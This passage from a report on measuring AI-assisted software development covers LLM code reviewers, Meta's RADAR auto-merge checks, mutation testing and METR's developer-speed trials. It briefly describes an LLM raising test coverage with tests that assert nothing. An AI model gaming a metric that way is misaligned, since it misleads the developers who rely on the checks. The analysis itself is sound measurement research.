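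Suppose a reviewer with these error rates checks 200 changes, of which 20 are defective. With the short prompt, it rejects nearly all of the 20 and about 19 of the 180 correct changes, so around half of its rejections are wrong. With the long prompt, it rejects about 29 of the correct changes, and 59% of its rejections are wrong. This share grows as defects become rarer. Changes in a real project are also harder to judge than benchmark programs, so a reviewer there would probably miss far more than 1% of defects.

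Researchers also have to know which programs are correct. With the benchmark's original items and scoring, the false-rejection rates were 41.9% and 60.7%. The much lower rates above come from a corrected set of programs and stricter scoring, and even there, many of the supposed false alarms were about defective programs. A team has the same problem when an author dismisses a review comment as wrong. Authors aren't neutral judges of their own code, so the team can have a second developer check a random sample of dismissed comments.

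### Review times at Atlassian and Meta

Atlassian's results were the opposite of Beko's. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026), based on a year of use in over 1,900 of the company's repositories, reports that the median time from opening to closing a pull request fell by 30.8% and the number of human comments by 35.6%. Human comments may have fallen because the LLM took over routine remarks, or they may have fallen because reviewers became less careful, as one respondent at Beko feared would happen once colleagues assumed that the bot had already found any problems. A team can tell which explanation is right only by tracking the defects that get past review.

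Meta has gone further and lets some changes into its code without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the system, called RADAR. An AI-written change usually has to pass these checks:

1. It must come from an approved source and stay out of sensitive areas, such as code subject to financial reporting law.
2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Depending on the source's record, only the safest 20 or 50% of changes may continue.
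3. An LLM reads the code and sorts each edit into safe categories, such as removing unused code, or risky ones, such as logic errors. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that everything is safe.
4. The approved change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Developers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The comparison is weak evidence of the quality of the automated review, because RADAR deliberately picks safe changes. In the paper's example setting, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then have an incident rate more than 13 times that of the rest, whoever reviewed them. A better test would send human reviewers a random sample of the changes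 that RADAR is ready to approve.

The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close was "over 330%" lower, which is impossible because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took over four times as long. Neither comparison is randomised, and simple changes would probably get through human review faster too.

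### Surveys of reviewers

Every year, JetBrains surveys hundreds of developers, infrastructure engineers and managers about continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD), the automated process of building, testing and releasing software (JetBrains, *The State of CI/CD 2026 Survey Is Now Open*, 2026). In the 2026 results, 48.8% of organisations used AI for at least one task connected with CI/CD, such as reviewing code or repairing tests, but only 8% ran AI steps directly within a build or test. Teams that used AI complained that the volume of generated changes slowed their reviews and made reliability hard to assess. Pogorelec's summary of the results, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026), does not give the share of teams with this complaint or the number of hours they lost.

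*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. This result is more useful for measurement because an agent that misunderstood the clinic's waiting-list rule while writing the code may well misunderstand it again during review, and neither the comment count nor the review time would show the mistake.

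Using AI for code review may not help reviewers keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. The teams with the most changes to review may have been the first to adopt AI review, which could hide a benefit. Respondents preferred solutions such as giving reviewers more time and making code authors do more of the checking.

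Review logs aren't enough to determine how much extra work AI-written code causes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of the same collection of agent pull requests reached opposite conclusions about review effort, depending on which agents and projects they included. Each company therefore has to measure its own reviews.

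A team can measure speed by the median total review time, counting only approvals by people and measuring small and large changes separately. The guardrail metric is the share of merged changes that the team later reverts or has to repair because of a fault. The team should wait 60 days after each merge before calculating this share, so that the code has time to reach users. Meta uses the same period to decide whether a type of automated change has a clean enough record to skip human review.

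### Tests that run code without checking it

Teams usually judge tests by coverage, the share of code that the tests execute. Coverage is useful for finding code that no test touches, but a test can execute a line without checking that it does the right thing. The clinic's rule that patients may move an appointment until 24 hours before it starts might look like this in Python:

```python
def can_move(hours_left):
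    return hours_left >= 24

def test_a():
    can_move(30)

def test_b():
    assert can_move(30)
    assert not can_move(10)

def test_c():
    assert can_move(24)
```

The first test runs the function but doesn't check the result. It would pass even if the function refused every patient, yet it gives the function 100% coverage. If a developer asks an LLM to raise coverage from 70% to 90%, the LLM can do so by writing dozens of such tests. Coverage is therefore as vulnerable to Goodhart's law as token use.

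A high mutation score is harder to achieve. A program makes small changes to the code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails.

mutation score = mutants caught ÷ mutants planted

| Mutant | `test_a` | `test_a` and `test_b` | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hours_left <= 24` | missed | caught | caught |
| always answer yes | missed | caught | caught |
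| `hours_left > 24` | missed | missed | caught |
| `hours_left >= 25` | missed | missed | caught |
| Mutation score | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The score depends on which faults the program plants. All three tests would miss a mutant with `>= 23`, which lets patients move an appointment an hour too late, so the 100% in the last column would become 80%. Some mutants don't change how the code behaves. If the system counts only whole hours, `> 23` means the same as `>= 24`, so no test can catch it, and the team must exclude it from the score. Running the tests once for every mutant takes a lot of computing time, which a team can reduce by planting faults only in the lines that a pull request changes.

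A high mutation score shows that the tests detect changes to the code, but not that the original code was correct. Suppose the developer had mistakenly written `> 24`. An LLM that works out the expected answers from the code might produce a test that expects a patient with exactly 24 hours left to be refused. This test would help catch mutants, but it would also fail as soon as someone corrected the rule. The expected answers in LLM-written tests therefore need to come from the requirements, and someone has to check them.

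Mutants can also guide an LLM in writing tests, as in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025). The method finds a planted fault that the existing tests miss, then has the LLM write a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. Each such test catches a fault that the existing tests missed. A tool that aims for coverage can't guarantee that, because it would accept `test_a`.

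Meta is also cautious about letting automation alter tests. A weak test makes later changes to the same code a little less safe. RADAR's LLM reviewer treats added tests as safe, but RADAR does not automatically merge changes from a set of agent instructions with "test" in its name, because Meta wants people to oversee changes to its testing infrastructure.

Coverage was also a poor sign of quality in a 2024 experiment on maintainability. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), developers added a feature to a Java program with or without an AI assistant. New unit tests appeared in 46% of the solutions written with AI and 31% of the others, but coverage was close to 70% in both groups. Among people with similar AI habits, advanced Java developers had about 10 percentage points less coverage than beginners. They may have tested less, or written fewer but more important tests,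 and we can't tell which from coverage alone.

A suitable speed metric for testing is the number of minutes a developer spends per change writing, checking and repairing tests. The mutation score of the changed lines can serve as the guardrail, and it is available before the merge, as soon as the tests have run on all the mutants.

### Hours per migrated unit

A migration moves existing code to a new library, language version or build system without changing what the software does for its users. Refactoring also leaves behaviour alone, but aims to make the code easier to work with. Both consist of many similar changes, so they are easier to count than features:

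hours per migrated unit = all working hours on the migration ÷ units migrated

A unit can be a file, a service or a repository (the stored code and history of one project). The hours should include finding the places to change, reviewing and releasing. Google counted an LLM-assisted migration as a success only if AI saved at least half of these hours, according to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*. For finished migrations, the company estimated the saving mostly from records of earlier migrations. For some unfinished ones, engineers estimated the saving on a set of changes, and the researchers extrapolated from that. The AI-written share of the merged code was a good proxy for time saved in most migrations, but it didn't always capture the full benefit.

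*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out in twelve months. The developers submitted 595 changes with 93,574 edits, and an LLM generated 74% of the changes and 69% of the edits. They estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. This estimate is weaker evidence than the exact edit counts might suggest, because it is a self-report by three people who liked the tool and it compares different migrations.

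Another common measure is the share of changes merged without edits. Adams and colleagues report that RACER, an LLM tool at Meta that does chores such as removing unused code, merged about 3,000 changes a week, and that 59% needed no human revisions. This share is easy to collect but doesn't measure how much time people spend reviewing and repairing the changes. Suppose a company migrates 100 repositories. Sixty need ten minutes of review each and no edits, and the other 40 need two hours of repairs each. The total is 90 hours, or an average of 54 minutes per repository, and the 40 difficult repositories take 80 of those hours. Raising the unedited share from 60% to 70% would save about 18 hours if the ten extra repositories were typical of the difficult ones, and much less if they were the easiest.

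The cost also depends on how similar the units are. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero and Williams, 2026) compares two campaigns that combined LLMs with conventional automation. One changed the packaging of Python code in about 1,900 candidate repositories that were very different from each other, and the other changed the build system of about 6,700 similar C++ repositories. Costs fell when the pipeline could compile and test a change before opening a pull request, and when a fix for one repository also worked for the next. An average over both campaigns would therefore poorly predict the cost of either kind of work.

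### Churn, complexity and warnings

Code churn is the share of newly merged lines that someone rewrites or deletes soon afterwards, for example within 30 days. If a team merges 1,000 lines and rewrites 150 of them in that time, churn is 15%. High churn can mean that the work was faulty, or that the team improves its code in small steps. In a migration, the team should exclude the old code from the count, since the goal is to delete it.

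Complexity measures estimate how hard code is to follow. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a piece of code, so it rises with every "if". Cognitive complexity, a newer measure in the code-checking tool SonarQube, is meant to reflect how hard the code is for people to understand. SonarQube also warns about possible faults, security problems and code that is hard to maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of projects that adopted Cursor, uses the number of warnings to estimate the effort needed to check them, because some are false alarms.

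*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) measured the same things before and after open-source repositories adopted coding agents, and compared these repositories with others that had not. The table shows the average change after adoption, adjusted for differences such as repository size and age.

| Monthly measure | No earlier AI tools | Earlier AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
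| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Duplicated code | +8% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) |

Repositories that had already used AI tools gained no measurable speed from agents, but their code still became more complex. They may have gained in ways that commits and lines of code don't capture. Also, nobody assigned the agents at random. A project may adopt one just as it starts an ambitious new feature, which would add both code and complexity.

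*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that the increase varied with how projects prepared for agents. Some projects keep files in the repository with instructions for agents, such as how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Complexity rose by 53% in repositories with the most basic instruction files and by 27% in those with more developed ones. Warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively, but that comparison is less reliable because warnings were somewhat high in the first group before adoption. Good instructions may lead to simpler code, or careful teams may write both better instructions and better code.

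### How long the next developer needs

Complexity and warnings are proxies for how much time another developer will need to change the code later, and Borg and colleagues measured that time directly. Their experiment took place in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly with completion and chat tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and had two phases:

1. Developers added a feature to a Java web application that finds recipes. Thirty-nine solutions used AI assistants and 37 did not. People who preferred AI were assigned to use it, so this phase was not randomised.
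2. Seventy-five other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

In all, 151 people completed a task, and 95% of them were professional developers. In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. The second phase gave these results:

| Second developer's result | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
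| CodeHealth (1 to 10, higher is better) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Perceived productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Median time was 37 minutes shorter for the AI-assisted code, but the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower (p = 0.56), so the true effect could be a considerable speedup or a considerable slowdown. The second phase had 75 participants against a target of 128, too few to detect small or medium effects reliably. Nearly half of all participants interrupted their work, so many of the times are their own estimates.

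Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code is generally much harder for the next developer to work with. If it had doubled that developer's time, the experiment would very probably have detected this. The experiment could not show what happens after a hundred such changes to the same system, when the complexity found in the repository studies might begin to cause problems. The second developers' changes gave some hint of this, since they made an already complex method worse in 55% of the solutions that began with AI, compared with 31% of the others.

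An average quality score can also hide growth in the codebase. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500 and received the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase. About 90% of the added lines were explanatory comments, tests and a large library. Each part may have been easy to read, but the application grew to over five times its original size, which leaves much more to maintain.

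### Documentation

LLMs write documentation so quickly that the number of pages is no longer a useful measure. In the first phase of *Echoes of AI*, developers added comments in 79% of solutions with AI and 54% without it. Borg and colleagues note that AI-written comments often just repeat what the code obviously does and become misleading if nobody updates them.

A better test is whether documentation helps someone who didn't write it. A team could give a new developer a small job, such as changing the clinic's reminder messages, and record how long it takes and how often the developer has to ask a colleague. Repeating the test with another newcomer after several months would show whether the documentation still matches the software.

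For maintenance work as a whole, the speed metric is hours per migrated repository, refactored module or documented module. The guardrail metric is how long a developer who didn't do that work takes to make the next comparable change to the same code. A team should wait about six months before reading the guardrail metric, so that there are enough later changes for a fair comparison. If the code rarely changes, the team can instead give several developers a small standard task, as Borg's experiment did.

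## What have experiments found about building features and fixing bugs?

Migrating one repository is similar to migrating the next, so a company can compare the hours each takes. New features and bugs vary much more. Building the clinic's rescheduling page might take four days, while fixing a misspelt reminder message might take five minutes, so a team's average time per task depends largely on which tasks came up that month. Randomised trials are the best way to separate the effect of AI from this variation.

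### Why chance should decide who uses AI

Randomly assigning AI use guards against the possibility that developers who use AI were already faster, or use it only for easy tasks. Chance can still give one group faster developers or easier tasks, and the 95% interval around a result shows roughly how much this could affect it.

Before-and-after comparisons lack this protection. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 open-source developers before and after coding agents arrived in their repositories. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did the reviews of 228 developers in repositories without agents. Without that comparison group, the change could have been mistaken for an effect of agents. The largest change that Awan could link to agents was a 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions.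 However, agents were not randomly assigned to repositories.

A trial can randomise AI use by task, by developer or by team. If it randomises by task, every developer does some tasks with AI and some without. Differences in skill between developers then largely cancel out, so the trial needs fewer participants. But participants must keep giving up AI for part of their work, and something they learn from the AI on one task may help them on the next.

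Some trials randomly assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. These trials need many more people than trials that randomize tasks, because some developers are much faster than others. They can also overstate the benefit to the company. If a developer with AI opens twice as many pull requests and a colleague without AI has to review them, the colleague gets less done, which widens the gap between the two.

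Assigning whole teams includes most of these effects on colleagues. But members of a team share a codebase, a manager and deadlines, so their results resemble each other and each extra person adds less information:

effective number of developers = developers ÷ (1 + (team size − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in results that is between teams rather than within them. With 160 developers in 20 teams of 8 and a ρ of 0.2, the trial is about as informative as one with 160 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 67 independent developers.

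### From task times to a time ratio

Most programming tasks are short and a few are very long. These invented times show how one long task can determine the result:

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a reminder message | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Add a field to a form | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Export a list of appointments | 45 | 36 | 0.8 |
| Sort the waiting list | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |
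| Find the fault when the clocks change | 600 | 660 | 1.1 |
| Total | 755 | 784 | 1.04 |

AI shortens four of the five tasks by 20%, but the total time rises by 4%. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting the result back gives 0.85, or 15% less time for a typical task. The total is what matters for payroll, but in a small trial it depends heavily on whether the longest task happens to be assigned to AI, so researchers usually work with logarithms.

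In a real trial, nobody does the same task both ways. Researchers instead fit a model to all the tasks. In its simplest form, it looks like this:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time) + error

"AI" is 1 for tasks with AI and 0 for the others. The forecast is how long the developer expected the task to take, recorded before the coin toss. Including it corrects for one group getting harder tasks. The estimated time ratio is *e* to the power of *b*. If *b* is 0.174, the ratio is 1.19, so tasks take 19% longer with AI. This ratio compares typical times, and it equals the ratio of average times only if times are about equally spread out in both groups.

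A task that takes half the time is done at twice the speed, so the same result can be reported as "50% less time" or "100% faster". Below, a change in time of −20% means tasks took 20% less time with AI, and +20% means they took 20% more.

### Trials with completion tools

The most widely quoted result is that programmers finished a task in 56% less time with GitHub Copilot (95% interval 21% to 89%). It comes from an experiment in 2022, when Copilot only completed code. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers and gave a random group access to the tool. All of them had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and automatic tests determined whether it worked. Some of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

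*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three field experiments on ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. A random subset of the 4,867 developers got access to a code completion tool. Those with access completed 26% more pull requests per week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. Although the paper is from 2025, the tools ran on models weaker than GPT-4.

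If developers worked the same hours and pull requests stayed the same size, 26% more pull requests would mean about 21% less time on each (1 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 0.79). But some of the increase may come from splitting the same work into more pull requests.

*How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an internal Google trial that timed 96 engineers on one fairly complex task, with or without three in-house AI features, including code completion. Engineers with the features took an estimated 21% less time, but the confidence interval was wide. The paper does not report which models the features used.

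### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

To time real work by people who knew their code well, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who contribute regularly to large open-source projects. The projects included the machine-learning libraries scikit-learn and Transformers and the Haskell compiler, according to *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Complex Systems' interview with one of the researchers. On average, the developers had five years' experience and 1,500 commits on their project, and the projects had over 1.1 million lines of code.

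Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the procedure:

1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed for that task.
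4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, submitted a pull request and made the changes that the reviewer asked for.
5. The developer reported the time spent before and after review.

When AI was allowed, participants could use any tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet in the editor Cursor, through its chat or early agent mode. When AI was not allowed, participants also had to switch off LLM code completion. METR paid them $150 an hour.

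The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval of +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the forecasts, the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly longer ones. The 19% estimate corrects for this.

The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI. In the labelled recordings, developers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed. They used it despite being told not to in only 3 of 54 recordings, so cheating can't account for much of the result.

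### Felt and measured speed

The developers had expected AI to save time, and afterwards they still believed it had. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 62 |
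| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were wrong about the difference AI made, but they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with actual times for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it.

The "measured" times are also self-reported, because developers recorded their own hours. But reporting how long a task just took is much easier than judging how long it would have taken without AI. Developers had to imagine that second time, while the researchers estimated it from other tasks.

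Several things may have made the work feel faster. In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time. Patrick McKenzie, who interviewed Becker for Complex Systems, pointed out that developers lose track of time when they are absorbed in a problem, though this also happens without AI.

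Becker said in the interview that, with so few participants, he would call self-reported speedups unreliable rather than always too optimistic. An organisation that estimates its savings by multiplying such speedups by its payroll could therefore mistake a loss for a gain, or the reverse.

### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations with surveys, interviews and 143 hours of labelled recordings. They found evidence for five:

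| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers expected too much of AI and kept using it when it didn't help | They forecast −24% and afterwards estimated −20% |
| They knew their projects very well | The slowdown was greater on familiar kinds of task |
| The projects were large and complex | Developers reported that AI made stray edits in large files |
| The AI was unreliable | They accepted less than 44% of its output, and 56% of developers often had to make major corrections |
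| Important knowledge wasn't written down | The models didn't know, for example, which odd-looking line old data still required |

One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the changes and solved it by hand. Another thought AI had saved three hours in their first use of Git hooks, which run scripts automatically when code changes. Both anecdotes fit the idea that AI helped most where the developer knew least. But the evidence for individual explanations is weak because the trial was too small to compare many subgroups reliably.

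The researchers also had early evidence from agents working alone on tasks from some of the same projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the main functionality correctly, but it left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. This helps explain how a model could do well on benchmarks while slowing down the people who used it, since the maintainer still had to find and fix everything the agent had neglected.

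### Objections to the first trial

The most obvious objection is that the developers lacked practice. Although 93% had used LLMs before, only 44% had used Cursor. But those who had used Cursor slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The trial can't rule out that people need several hundred hours of practice to work well with AI.

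Developers may also have done more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.16). If the extra lines were useful tests or features, the time figure understates what they achieved. But developers who said in the survey that AI had made their tasks grow were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against this explanation for the slowdown.

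Participants knew which tasks allowed AI, and several said that being in an experiment had led them to overuse it. They could also choose the order of their tasks, so they might have saved those without AI for when they had more energy, though none reported doing so. They were paid by the hour, which gave them little reason to hurry, but this applied equally to tasks with and without AI.

The effect of the two-hour limit per task is harder to assess, because small, well-defined tasks suit both an LLM and an expert who already knows where to make the change. A developer who would have given an AI a whole new feature had to split it into smaller tasks for the trial.

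None of these objections clearly removes the slowdown, but they limit how widely the result applies. So does the interval, which begins at only +2%. The researchers warned that their participants did not represent most developers and that better models could speed up the same people.

### Why the trials disagree

The trials seem to contradict each other, but they measured different work in different ways:

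| | GitHub | Three companies | Google | METR, first trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Completion, 2022 | Completion, models weaker than GPT-4 | In-house features, published 2024 | Chat and early agents, early 2025 |
| Task | Small new program | Ordinary work | One set task | Ordinary work |
| Developers knew the code | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Measure | Time until tests pass | Pull requests per week | Time to finish | Time including changes after review |
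| Result | −56% time | +26% pull requests | −21% time | +19% time |

A simple web server has no old code to understand, and its JavaScript probably resembles many examples in the model's training data. The programmers who built it were also finished once it passed the tests. METR's participants had to satisfy reviewers with high standards for style and documentation, so their measured time included correcting the AI's work. These differences alone could turn a large time saving into a small one or a slowdown.

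The company experiments and METR's trial probably got different results largely because they used different measures. METR defined each task before randomizing it, so developers couldn't appear faster by splitting a pull request in two. Becker and colleagues point to another field experiment, by Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), that found a 55% increase in output but measured it in lines of code. The companies also employed a much wider range of developers than the small group of experts in METR's trial.

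No trial changed just one of these features, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement each one explains. Averaging the four results would be a mistake because they mix percentages of time with percentages of pull requests.

### METR's follow-up in late 2025

In August 2025, METR started a larger trial to see whether newer tools had changed the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some smaller and newer. METR again decided at random whether AI was allowed on each task, but now paid developers $50 an hour. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread among open-source developers during the year.

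| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| The 10 who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| The 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative figures mean tasks took less time with AI. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so each result is compatible with either a considerable time saving or a small slowdown. The earlier +19% and the later −18% are hard to compare because they cover different groups of people, and participants had also become choosier about which tasks they submitted.

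METR (2026) considers the follow-up an unreliable measure of AI's effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, including people from the first trial. Developers who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the trial lost many of the people who may gain the most. The lower pay probably made this worse, because $50 an hour was less compensation for working without AI.

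Between 30% and 50% of the participants METR surveyed said they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and three take only two. AI reduces the total from 100 hours to 69, a change of −31%. If the developer withholds the three tasks with the largest savings from the trial, it compares 63 hours with 70 and estimates −10%. Randomizing fairly doesn't correct this, because the three tasks are withheld before randomization.

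Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had been randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of these tasks. If people give up mainly on the hardest tasks, work without AI looks faster than it really is. For these reasons, METR thinks its figures probably understate the time AI saved these developers.

Agents also made task time difficult to measure. Suppose a bug would take a developer 60 minutes to fix by hand. With an agent, the developer writes instructions for 10 minutes, works on something else for 50 while the agent runs, and then checks the result for 15. The elapsed time is 75 minutes, 25% more than by hand, but the developer spends only 25 minutes on the bug, 58% less. Participants found it hard to report their time in such cases, and this error could bias the estimate in either direction.

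Some participants also said that they wrote different amounts of tests and documentation with AI, so the same task description might lead to different products with and without it. Others took on different types of work because agents were good at them. Time saved on a task that a developer would not have done without AI isn't necessarily worth as much as time saved on one they would have done anyway.

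METR still thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, based partly on conversations with participants, but it considers the trial data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The data are public, which has allowed others to reanalyse them by type of task.

### How far the tools have moved

METR also measures what models can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the first trial. The tasks in that trial took two hours on average, so the model probably couldn't have done many of them reliably without help.

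By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people that METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The participants' main complaint in early 2025, that most of the AI's output was unusable, is therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

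Time horizons are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Doubling the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, while longer tasks become steadily harder. The growth from 50 minutes to 27 hours was all in the range where longer tasks are harder.

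Performance also drops when success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI capabilities, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

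A horizon, like a benchmark score, describes a model working alone, so a 30-fold increase in it does not mean that developers work 30 times as fast. But the increase is far too large for the early-2025 trial to remain a guide to current tools. Its +19% result applies to maintainers using chat and early agents. Its more lasting lesson is that experienced people can misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

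### Redesigned experiments

METR has proposed six ways to continue, and each gives up something that the original design had.

METR could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. More people would then agree to work without AI for a few days, and METR could check more closely that they finished every task. This is the most direct fix, but each additional participant raises the cost, and a short experiment can't include a feature that takes weeks to build.

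If the trial randomly assigned AI to developers instead of tasks, developers would have much less reason to hold back particular tasks, since each would know whether all their tasks would be done with or without AI. But even more people might refuse to take part if they could be assigned to work without AI for the whole trial. METR also expects this design to be worse at detecting an effect with the same number of participants.

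Observational data, such as commit records and transcripts of work with agents, include the enthusiastic users who refuse to join trials. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code wrote about 4% of GitHub commits. These records show how people use AI on real work, but not how the same work would have gone without it, and Awan's study shows that a general trend can easily look like an effect of agents.

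Researchers can survey the same users cheaply, but the first trial is a strong reason to distrust their answers about speed. Better questions may help. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made people's work and how much more valuable their output became. Separating the two questions removes one source of confusion, though respondents still have to imagine the work without AI.

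METR will also keep testing agents working alone. These evaluations are repeatable and don't require developers to give up AI, but they measure capability and would not have detected the slowdown of early 2025.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted the remaining proposal, which is to give everyone the same fixed task. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed uplift of 8 ÷ 4.4 = 1.8, or about 45% less time.

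This design avoids several faults of the follow-up. Participants never had to work without AI and could not withhold tasks, and counting only active human time makes agents running in the background less of a problem. But the pilot lacks the variety of real work. Its task, making a script faster, is also one that AI should do well, because anyone can measure the result within minutes.

The ratio of 1.8 compares two models and does not show how much either improves on working by hand. METR could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the ratios to track progress over the years. The product would apply only to this task, and not, for example, to a maintainer fixing a bug in ten-year-old code.

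## Which tasks and which developers gain most?

METR's fixed-task pilot measured speed uplift on a single task. An organisation whose developers write features, fix faults and document code also needs to know which of these tasks an LLM helps with most and which developers benefit. Comparing averages from different trials can't show this, because the trials differed in many ways besides the task.

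### Comparing within one study

When two studies test different developers on different tasks, a difference in their results may not come from experience. Suppose a laboratory study finds that AI cuts the time students need for a small program by 40%, and a company finds that its senior developers save 10% on ordinary work. The students were less experienced, but they also had an easier task, with no old code to read and no reviewer to satisfy. If the company's junior developers also saved 10% on its ordinary work, experience would not explain the difference.

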